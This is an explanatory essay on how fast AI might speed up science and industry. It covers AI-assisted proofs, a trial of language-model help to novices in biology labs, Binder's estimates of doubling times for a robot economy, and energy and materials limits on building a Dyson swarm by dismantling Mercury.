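On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code.

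The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted it. This is unusually strong evidence that the proof is correct. The Clay Institute has not yet decided whether to award its prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

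The status of the Navier–Stokes results is less clear. Mathematicians told NPR they believed OpenAI's proof was technically correct. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University have since claimed a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force acting on it. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported in November that the pair had not yet released a numerical calculation that their proof depends on.

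Computers have checked these results much more thoroughly than people have understood them. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him and that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who found it very difficult to get any human understanding from OpenAI's 166-page proof. Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the equations could lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft, but knowing only whether the equations break down doesn't provide it. AI might be able to use such proofs before people understand them, though this hasn't yet produced a better aircraft.

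We also can't easily tell how much sooner AI solved the famous problems than people would have. Mathematicians were already getting close to solving Navier–Stokes. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had worked towards a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without using AI, and shared that work months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking his 900-page draft. OpenAI's hundreds of smaller results are probably better evidence of a general speed-up, because people probably weren't about to solve all of them.

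### Biology and hands-on laboratory work

AI has also replaced some experiments in biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to millions of years of researchers' work. AlphaFold could do this partly because it learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Few areas of biology have such a large and consistent dataset.

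Much other work in biology depends on hands-on laboratory skill, and randomised trials can measure how much AI helps. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

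Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core series of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also tended to get further through the other tasks.

The participants' difficulties suggest why good answers on a screen weren't enough. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

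So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, Hong and colleagues would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success about a quarter less likely or more than twice as likely.

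The trial's models are also old. It ran from June to August 2025, and participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available only in the last few weeks. Newer models may give far fewer wrong instructions, and trained scientists can spot errors that novices miss. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI could direct experienced technicians or laboratory robots, as Amodei envisions. But it does show that in 2025, models that scored better than experts on biology tests still gave beginners little help with laboratory work.

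## How fast automated factories could multiply

A new invention changes little until factories can make it in large numbers, and a Dyson sphere would take far more factories than exist today. People who hold the fast view expect an industrial explosion to supply those factories. We can roughly estimate how fast that explosion could be from records of what industry uses today.

### Why factories need workers to multiply

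A company with 100 machines and 100 operators gains little by buying another 100 machines, because it has nobody to run them. It can hire people away from other companies, but the whole economy has a limited number of workers, and new ones take about 20 years to grow up. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that this shortage has always held back physical production. People consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest only replaces buildings and equipment that have worn out.

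AGI would remove this limit if it could control robots as well as it does office work. Robots are manufactured, so the economy could make workers along with everything else. It could then reinvest most of its output, and growth would depend on how quickly machines can make more machines. Such an economy could grow for a long time without inventing anything. Standard economic theory holds that rich countries need new ideas to keep growing, but it assumes that nobody can manufacture workers.

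### The von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output. Suppose an economy has only one good, a machine that makes copies of itself. If new machines are built at a rate of 90% of the stock per year and 10% of the stock wears out per year, the stock grows at 80% per year. Because new machines start work immediately, growth compounds continuously, and the stock doubles in (ln 2)/0.8 ≈ 0.87 years, or a little over ten months.

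A real economy has many goods, and each requires others. Steel mills need electricity, power stations need machinery, and machinery needs steel. *Input-output tables*, which governments compile from surveys of businesses, record what each industry buys from every other. If an economy reinvests everything and all its industries grow at the same rate g, their output has to satisfy

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

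Here x lists the output of every industry. Ax is the part that industries use up as materials and fuel, Dx replaces worn-out equipment and buildings, and gKx is the new capital they need to grow at rate g. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of g at which this equation balances with every industry producing a positive amount.

The solution also gives the proportions in which the economy has to produce its goods. An economy with plenty of shops and too few steel mills can't grow at the von Neumann rate until it builds more steel mills.

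### What American production data imply

Binder applied this method to the United States in his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The first part uses 2017 tables for 398 industries and data on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. He assumed robots and AI do all the work but production methods otherwise stay the same. If this labour cost nothing and factories kept their present hours, the economy could grow at a continuous rate of 0.61 a year, doubling in about 14 months. If every plant ran around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, pausing only for maintenance and similar tasks, the economy could double in about ten months.

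Binder added the cost of building the robots and computers. He assumed a mass-produced robot body would cost $30,000 and do the work of about four people, since it hardly needs to rest. If its work is worth $30 an hour, it pays for itself in six weeks. For computing, he used Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations per second. On that basis, one server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 workers. These costs reduce the growth rate on emergency hours only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.79.

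By Binder's own figures, a tenfold increase in these costs would cut the rate on emergency hours from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthen the doubling time from under 11 months to 18, though his essay says it would not affect growth significantly. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain spans a factor of 10,000, so the increase could be more than tenfold. An economy that doubles every 18 months would still grow far faster than any in history.

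The result doesn't depend much on using American data. Binder also used coarser tables for 18 rich countries, assuming free labour, and found an average growth rate of 0.54 a year. That average excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their data. Germany had the lowest rate, 0.39, which implies a doubling time of 1.8 years.

The next table shows how the doubling time in the American model changes as Binder adds one cost after another:

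| What the model includes | Present hours | Emergency hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| Also a doubling of mining and fossil-fuel costs | 1.4 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| Also construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| Also consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

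Binder expects a robot economy to operate somewhere between emergency hours and every hour of the week.

### Construction delays

A half-built factory produces nothing, and the faster the economy grows, the more it loses from construction delays. In the example with one good, suppose each new machine takes half a year to start work. The growth rate g then satisfies g = 0.9e^(−g/2) − 0.1, so it falls from 0.8 to 0.575, and the doubling time rises from ten months to 14. If each machine takes two years to start work, the doubling time is also two years.

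Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could build most industrial buildings in three to six months. The average delay between materials arriving and the building being finished would be about half that, because much of the material arrives late in the project. The table above uses a more cautious six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Even with two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the economy could double in 18 months on emergency hours, if nothing else slowed it.

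Advanced chips are a harder case. TSMC's first Arizona plant took about four years from announcement to volume production. If chip factories always took four years and chip output had to double every year, chipmakers would need 15 factories under construction for every one in operation. Binder doubts that chips would slow the rest of industry, because they account for a small part of the capital that a fast-growing economy needs, and chipmakers could start more factories early to make up for the long construction time. He also suggests older kinds of chip would be much easier to produce in bulk than the most advanced ones. But he admits he hasn't studied the problem in detail. His tables also give average spending for whole industries, so they can't show whether ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, could double its output every year.

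### Ore and energy

As industry grows, miners have to dig poorer deposits. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's equipment and buildings would require mining about as much copper as people have mined in all of history. Binder estimates that in an economy five times as large as today's, miners would work ore with 0.25% copper and need twice as much equipment per tonne. At ten times today's size, the ore would contain about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, most copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock instead of separate mineral grains, and the energy needed to extract them may jump a hundredfold or more.

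Mining is such a small part of the economy that these costs have little effect on growth. Allowing for poorer metal ores reduces Binder's growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Manufacturers could also replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is far more abundant. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

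Oil is scarcer. Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning so much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. He therefore calculated how fast an economy could grow if it ran entirely on electricity, using projected costs for 2030, emergency hours and no construction delays. The economy would double in about 17 months with nuclear power, or in about 18 months with solar panels and four hours of battery storage.

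Both are much slower than the 11 months Binder found for an economy that runs on today's mix of fuels. The solar figure is also too optimistic, since he has accepted that four hours of storage isn't enough for a reliable supply. So "roughly every year" fairly summarizes his results for an economy that burns fossil fuels, but two years is closer for a clean economy with today's technology.

### Who would buy the output

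Growth also slows if people consume part of what the economy makes. In the example with one good, if owners reinvest only half of the net output, the economy grows at a rate of 0.4 a year and doubles every 21 months. Binder likewise finds that an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months. Consumption would double at the same pace, so people wouldn't have to live frugally for long.

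Factories usually expand because someone will buy their products. During an industrial explosion, most of those products would be machinery, steel and power equipment, bought by other factories. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from 4.7% to nearly 20%. Factory owners would keep buying as long as they wanted more industrial capacity, even if consumers ran out of things to want.

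Binder estimates that bringing everyone in the world to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings. Owners would need other reasons to expand much further, such as competition between countries. Suppose two countries start out equal and can grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years, the first produces more than twice as much as the second and can use that output to make weapons. Rivalry could keep growth going well after most people had everything they wanted, but it seems a less reliable motive for the 43 doublings between today's energy use and a Dyson sphere.

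### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy produces far too few machines and too many consumer services to grow at the von Neumann rate. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models how long it would take to shift production, starting on the day when AI and robots can do every job. He uses a coarser table of 71 American industries and assumes a planner who always invests where it speeds up growth most, while consumption stays at its present level.

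Machinery and metal production double within months, because the country starts with so little of either. Electricity and other utilities take longest, since they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of expensive equipment. Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size. If factories keep their present hours and new equipment starts work at once, utilities double after 4.3 years, again after another 1.9 years and a third time 1.5 years after that. If factories run emergency hours instead, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays raise this to about four.

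If the economy also saves at most half of its output, and construction takes half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. Even if it saves only 30% and construction takes a year, the first doubling takes less than seven years. Tearing down existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most, because people still use most buildings and a house contains little that a factory needs.

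The result may not depend on the unrealistic assumption of a planner. In a simpler model, investors put 13% of national output each year into a separate, fully automated sector, and total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1% each year, doubling takes about 12 years. The smaller investment is less than a hundredth of the larger one, but the automated sector can make up the difference by doubling seven times.

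Moorhouse interviewed Binder for the Forethought podcast in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a broader objection, that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That's fair, because Binder assumes that machines can do every necessary job and that owners can invest as they like. He says that economists who predict slow growth may be right that full automation won't happen. But his figures make it hard to expect growth of only 3% a year if full automation does happen.

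### Whether robots could do the work

IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes a factory near Mount Fuji where the Japanese company FANUC has used robots to assemble other robots around the clock since 2001. But assembly is only the last step, and to reproduce without people, robots would also have to do the mining, smelting, chipmaking and repairs.

Industrial robot arms are stronger and more precise than human arms, but until recently engineers had to program every movement. Newer robots can learn from human demonstrations, and some can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Prices are also falling. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid, the G1, for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. In his series, however, Binder puts the current cost of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, because companies build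 them in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering. The $30,000 robot he describes, which could replace four workers, doesn't exist yet.

Good figures for how many humanoid robots companies make are hard to find. Ajeya Cotra recalled the number as thousands or tens of thousands in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a discussion with the journalist Timothy B. Lee. They discussed when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems could maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

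Much of their disagreement is about robots' bodies. Cotra thinks today's humanoids have limited use mainly because they lack intelligence, which better AI would provide. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply the right force, so a person can pick up something fragile without crushing it. This is much harder for robots than dancing.

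Binder has a good answer to concerns about robots' dexterity. People have farmed and welded with prosthetic hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. A patient AI could probably do a great deal with crude hands, especially if engineers redesigned tools to suit them. Lee partly agrees, saying that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, though the world's machines might need bigger knobs first.

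He is more worried about reliability. A human body can work for decades and heals its own small injuries, while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. In Binder's example, a robot earns about $5,000 a week and repays its cost in six weeks. If an elbow motor fails every week, most of those earnings could go on repairs. Lee also points to Starship, a company whose delivery robots seemed to work well when he saw them six years earlier. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He expects the step from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or more affordable robots to take 10 to 20 years.

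Growth is much faster in Binder's model, which on emergency hours has more than 20 million robots about four years after full automation and hundreds of millions by year eight. But Lee's timeline starts with a prototype and AI that may not yet be able to run factories, while Binder's assumes AI can already do everything a skilled worker can. Such AI might fix a faulty elbow much sooner than today's engineers could.

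Knowledge could also be a bottleneck. Lee thinks that if everyone who worked in the world's chip factories disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, restarting the factories could take decades, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, since chips are scarce and profitable. She adds that AI might become good enough at learning to work out the rest by trial and error. Her argument about incentives is more convincing for chip factories than for the thousands of less profitable suppliers they depend on.

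Lee expects many industries to automate 95–99% of a job and keep a person for the rest, such as carrying parts or repairing a broken machine. He suspects modern industry would then still need tens of millions of people, because the work is spread over so many places and a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site. These workers could largely follow instructions from AI, which he thinks could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. Rapid industrial growth can therefore begin before AI is self-sufficient, while people still do part of the work.

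Cotra and Lee mostly agree about what to watch over the next two or three years. Rapid growth in the number of humanoid robots, along with lower prices and easier repairs, would move Lee towards Cotra's view. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, Cotra would expect the robot route to take longer. She also considers a second route, in which superintelligent AI develops tiny self-replicating machines based on biology and doesn't need humanoids.

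### Faster growth with existing technology

Binder also asked how much faster the economy could grow if it stopped building for human workers. Robots don't need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. When the economy doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment, because after a few years it makes up a negligible share of all equipment. Cheaper machines that wear out sooner would allow faster growth.

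If robots are cheap, some old production methods would also become attractive again. Over the past 70 years, American industry has used more and more machinery to save labour, and the growth rate it could reach with free labour has more than halved. A steel mill from 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but needed less equipment per tonne of steel, so with robots doing the work, the old design would be better for growing quickly.

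With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The estimate assumes emergency hours and includes robot costs and construction delays, but not consumption or the depletion of ores and fuels. He is most confident about removing offices and other things that only people need. The savings from short-lived equipment are much less certain.

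### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, describes how growth might speed up in stages. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through a camera and telling them what to do next. Forethought estimates that this would raise physical output to roughly ten times today's level, by multiplying a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers moving to manual jobs. That seems high, because the workers would still have to share today's machines. In Binder's model, moving all plants to emergency hours raises the possible growth rate by only about 40%.

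In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and start to multiply. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Forethought estimates that it could double in about a year if AI did all the thinking but physical technology stayed the same. It uses two methods. The first compares the yearly output of American manufacturing with the value of its equipment and buildings, and the second compares a robot's earnings with its price. The first method is a simpler version of Binder's calculation, so the agreement between Forethought and Binder isn't strong independent evidence.

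Growth would then accelerate as factories learned to make robots more cheaply. In many industries, costs halve after a certain number of doublings in total production. Forethought expects the stock of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the stock, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, and the three after those would take three months each. The stock would double 12 times in 5.6 years, becoming about 4,000 times as large. This assumes that costs keep falling by the same proportion with each doubling of production, even though factories would have much less time than usual to learn from each generation of robots.

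The third stage is nanotechnology, and Forethought suggests that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. It bases this on how fast animals multiply. Fruit flies can double in number within days, and rats in about six weeks. Both have brains and can carry out fairly complicated behaviour, unlike bacteria, which can double within hours.

Rats are an imperfect comparison because a self-replicating industry would have to make chips, engines and power lines from ore and sunlight, while a rat only has to make more rats from food that other organisms have already made.

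### The energy needed to build an energy system

Binder looked for a firmer limit in the *energy payback time*, the time an energy system takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if nothing else limited growth, an economy that ran on such panels couldn't grow faster than 10% a day, so it would need at least a week to double. Today's solar panels have a payback time of about a year.

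Much of a solar panel's weight is there to help it survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder, with help from Anthropic's Claude, designed a system that only has to last one year. Its panels are plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which machines roll out and staple to the ground. The film contains two layers of *perovskite*, a crystal that absorbs light so well that half a thousandth of a millimetre is enough. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning rust into iron, supply power at night, and aluminium lines carry it 1,000 km. If manufacturing used as much energy as present industrial processes do, the whole system would generate the energy needed to make it in 10.4 days.

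The factories that make these parts also take energy to build. Normally this hardly matters, because a factory spreads the cost over decades of production. But if industry doubles every two weeks, most factories are only a few weeks old and have made few products. Binder therefore writes the full payback time in days as 10.4 + 154g, where g is the daily growth rate. Since g can't exceed 1 divided by the payback time, the fastest possible rate solves

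g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

This gives growth of 5.4% a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Including the time needed to process materials and build factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Across his four designs, which differ in whether they include storage and long power lines, the minimum doubling time ranges from 9 to 23 days.

The design relies on several things that nobody has yet shown to work at this scale. Perovskite cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, which would mean 22–25% for a whole panel, but no company mass-produces them. The battery needs a catalyst that lasts a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. Claude also estimated how light the factories could be, and its estimate for the trucks that deliver materials implies that they recoup their energy 19 times as fast as the trucking industry does today.

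Even if all these parts work, the energy supply would double every two weeks only if everything else kept up. Binder's input-output model assumes present production methods and leaves out the buildings and services that people need. When he made energy completely free in the model, the economy's doubling time fell only from about seven months to five and a half, and machine tools and steel became the limit. He thinks that robots, vehicles and chips, with their long supply chains, could be harder to speed up than energy. So 16 days is a limit for one industry that depends on unproven parts, not a forecast for the whole economy.

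The same reasoning limits how fast nanotechnology could multiply. Some algae double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances. Tiny machines that had to do both would need batteries and power lines, so Binder expects them to take weeks to double as well. If they could use all their energy where they collected it, he can't rule out doubling times of several days.

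### Which elements would run short

Binder also calculated how much of each element his solar power system would require. The world now uses about 18 terawatts (TW) of power, and covering all the land on Earth with his panels would provide about 6,000 TW. The table gives the requirements in millions of tonnes. Reserves are the deposits that miners could profitably extract today.

| Element | For 100 TW | For 1,000 TW | For 6,000 TW | Known reserves |
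|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 at most |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6 |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 |

Caesium and iodine, which both go into the perovskite, run short first, at less than 100 TW, only two and a half doublings from today. Industry could extract iodine from seawater at a higher price, and Binder thinks panels without caesium should be possible. Tin and nickel reserves run out before 1,000 TW, although poorer deposits contain at least another 200 million tonnes of nickel. Copper runs out a little after that, and iron when the panels cover about half the land. These amounts are enough to build the system once, but each panel lasts only a year, so industry would also have to recycle nearly everything or keep mining at the same pace.

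Shortages of particular elements would therefore force engineers to change the design several times, but they probably wouldn't stop growth before industry ran out of land. Industry would cover all the land after only a little over eight doublings of today's energy use, and waste heat could limit growth sooner. The other 35 or so doublings needed for a Dyson sphere would have to happen almost entirely in space.

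## What building a Dyson sphere would take

Physicists can calculate the energy, materials and orbits for a Dyson sphere fairly well. Whether anyone could build the machines is much less clear.

### Dyson's proposal

The idea began as a way to find aliens. Dyson reasoned in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, published in June 1960, that a civilisation whose industry kept growing would eventually need more matter and energy than its planet could supply. At only 1% a year, industry would grow a trillionfold in about 3,000 years, a very short time compared with the life of a star.

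Dyson used Jupiter as an example source of building material. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere with twice the radius of Earth's orbit, would form a layer two to three metres thick, enough for living space and machinery. Taking Jupiter apart would require as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. The finished structure would have to get rid of all the energy it absorbed, so it would glow in infrared light, which astronomers could look for. Dyson did not claim that people would build one around the Sun.

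Dyson's 1960 paper mentions a "spherical shell", which many readers took to be solid. Later that year, he explained that he meant a loose swarm of objects on separate orbits.

### Why a solid shell would fail

The Sun would pull every part of a solid shell inwards, and the parts would have to hold one another up by pressing together, like the stones of an arch. The resulting pressure is GMρ/2r, where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, ρ the density of the material and r the shell's radius. For steel at Earth's distance from the Sun, this is about 3.5 × 10¹² pascals, thousands of times more than steel can bear. Making the shell thicker wouldn't help, because the pressure doesn't depend on thickness. Spinning the shell could hold up its equator but not its poles.

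A solid shell also wouldn't stay in place. The Sun's gravitational pulls on the different parts of a uniform shell cancel out, so if a comet knocked the shell sideways, nothing would bring it back, and it would eventually drift into the Sun. *Engineering the implausible?* (von Hippel, 2025) reports a calculation in which the gravity of a second star supports such a structure, but the Sun has no companion star.

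A swarm avoids both problems. Each collector orbits the Sun as a planet does, so it doesn't need its neighbours to hold it up.

### Why growth would have to leave Earth

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. This hardly matters at present. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts for the human-made greenhouse effect. People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, while Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. But after six doublings, energy use would be 64 times as high, or about 1% of that sunlight, and waste heat would be nearly as strong as today's human-made greenhouse effect.

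The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so if waste heat adds a fraction x to the sunlight Earth absorbs, the temperature rises from T to T × (1 + x)^(1/4). Earth's surface averages about 288 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), so by this estimate, adding 1% warms it by about 0.7°C. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the physical limits of civilisations, gives a similar figure in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What Happens After Superintelligence?* He says that using 100 times as much energy would warm the world by about one degree.

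The true figure is probably higher, because the formula leaves out effects that amplify warming, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. In one test against climate simulations, Balbi and Lingam calculated 0.36°C of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. Greenhouse gases have already warmed Earth by more than 1°C.

Another four doublings would raise waste heat to 17% of absorbed sunlight and warm Earth by about 12°C. Balbi and Lingam find that if energy use grew by about 1% a year, an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. That growth amounts to about 14 doublings, so an economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach the same point in about 14 years.

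The amount of heat that energy use adds to Earth depends on the energy source. Nuclear power, fossil fuels and power beamed down from space all add heat that Earth wouldn't otherwise have had. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so they add heat only if they are darker than what they cover. For example, a panel that reflects 10% of sunlight absorbs 90%, while sand that reflects 30% absorbs 70%. If the panel covers that sand and turns 22% of the sunlight that hits it into electricity, it adds about one unit of heat for every unit of electricity. On ground that reflects 15%, the same panel adds about a quarter of a unit, compared with about three units for a nuclear plant.

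Ground solar could support a few more doublings than nuclear power for the same warming, but it would soon run out of land. Further growth would require moving factories and computers into space, as well as power stations.

### How long 44 doublings would take

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 19 trillion times as much as people use. Reaching that level takes 44 doublings, one more than for the sphere Christiano described, which would capture about half of the Sun's output. The table shows how long this takes at three different speeds:

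| Doubling time | Until energy use is 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs | Until it equals that sunlight | Until it equals the Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 180 years | 380 years | 1,320 years |
| 1 year | 6 years | 13 years | 44 years |
| 1 month | 6 months | 13 months | 3 years 8 months |

A 30-year doubling time means growth of 2.3% a year, close to the average growth in world energy use since 1960. Binder calculated a doubling time of roughly one year for a fully automated economy that still burns fossil fuels. A doubling time of one month would require much better technology than today's.

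The constant doubling time in the table is an assumption, not a forecast. Growth could speed up as factories improve, or stall for years while people learn to run industry in space. At one doubling a month, factories near Mercury would have to make nearly everything themselves, because even an efficient direct flight from Earth takes about three and a half months. Towards the end, growth would slow as new collectors began to block one another's light.

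Different parts of the economy could also grow at different rates. A small, separate industry could start in space and multiply much faster than industry on Earth.

### Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury

The best-known plan uses such an industry. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) proposed it in *Eternity in six hours*, which examines how easily a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies. They found that the launches would take only about six hours of the Sun's energy, but they then had to explain how a civilisation could collect it.

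They chose Mercury because it is close to the Sun and contains a lot of iron. Half of its mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would provide 3.92 kg of material per square metre, equivalent to iron half a millimetre thick. Large, light mirrors would focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. Machines would build the swarm in a repeating cycle:

1. One square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface supplies the first power.
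2. Machines mine rock and use a tenth of the available energy to throw it into space, for example with *mass drivers*, which are long electromagnetic launchers. Lifting one kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules. The other nine-tenths of the energy goes on processing the material or is lost as heat.
3. Factories turn half of the material into collectors and put them into orbit around the Sun. This takes five years.
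4. The collectors send power back to Mercury. A third of the sunlight they catch arrives as usable energy.
5. The extra power lifts more rock, which becomes more collectors.

On these assumptions, Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

The plan is fast because each collector soon supplies as much energy as it took to build. If only a tenth of the energy goes into launching and only half of the material is usable, one square metre of collector takes about 700 megajoules to build. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, it delivers about 3,000 watts, so it supplies that much energy in less than three days. In a year, it supplies enough to build about 135 more square metres.

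Those new collectors start work only after five years, so the growth rate g satisfies g = 135e^(−5g). This gives growth of about 0.98 a year, or a doubling every eight and a half months. A simplified calculation on this basis gives a total of about 35 years, close to the 31 in the paper. It also shows which assumptions matter most:

| Assumption | Approximate time to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|
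| As in the paper | 35 years |
| The first solar array is a thousandth of the size | 42 years |
| Only a hundredth of the energy goes into launching | 60 years |
| Making collectors takes 20 years | 110 years |
| Making collectors takes six months | 6 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg say the details aren't very important as long as each round of collectors powers a larger one. The table largely supports this, because even a large increase in the energy needed adds only a few decades. The time it takes to make a collector matters more. Someone who expects superintelligence to shorten it to months could reasonably expect a sphere within a decade, if nothing else got in the way.

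But the 31 years start only once automated mines and factories are running on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can eventually automate any task they can do, and they expect self-replicating machines and AI to become available over "the next few millennia". They show that the project is physically possible if the technology exists, but they don't estimate how long AI would take to invent it.

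### How much energy it takes to dismantle a planet

Taking Mercury apart would require about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, its *gravitational binding energy*, which is the energy needed to separate all its matter against its own gravity. People would need almost three billion years to use that much energy at the present rate, but the Sun emits it in 79 minutes. If the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch, and a tenth of that goes into launching material, dismantling the planet would take about 40 hours of the Sun's output.

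A large swarm would therefore have plenty of energy for the work. The difficulty is using so much of it on one small planet.

### Whether Mercury would melt

The blogger thequantummilkman pointed out in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that the launch equipment would melt. If machines removed most of Mercury in four years, and each joule used for launching released another joule as heat on the surface, Mercury would have to reach more than 7,000 kelvins to radiate that heat away, which is hotter than the surface of the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures could easily imply more heat, since they assume only a tenth of the energy goes into launching.

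If engineers limited the surface temperature instead, they would have to work more slowly. The next table shows how long the job would take at different temperatures, again with as much energy becoming heat as goes into launching:

| Surface temperature | What happens at about this temperature | Time to remove all of Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Rock glows red | 13,000 years |
| 2,000 K | Iron and most rock melt | 840 years |
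| 3,000 K | Iron and rock boil | 170 years |
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant known materials melt | 50 years |

This calculation is a serious objection to the 31-year figure. It is simple and comes from a pseudonymous blogger, but the physics is standard and easy to check. Faster factories wouldn't help, because the limit is how quickly a hot planet can cool.

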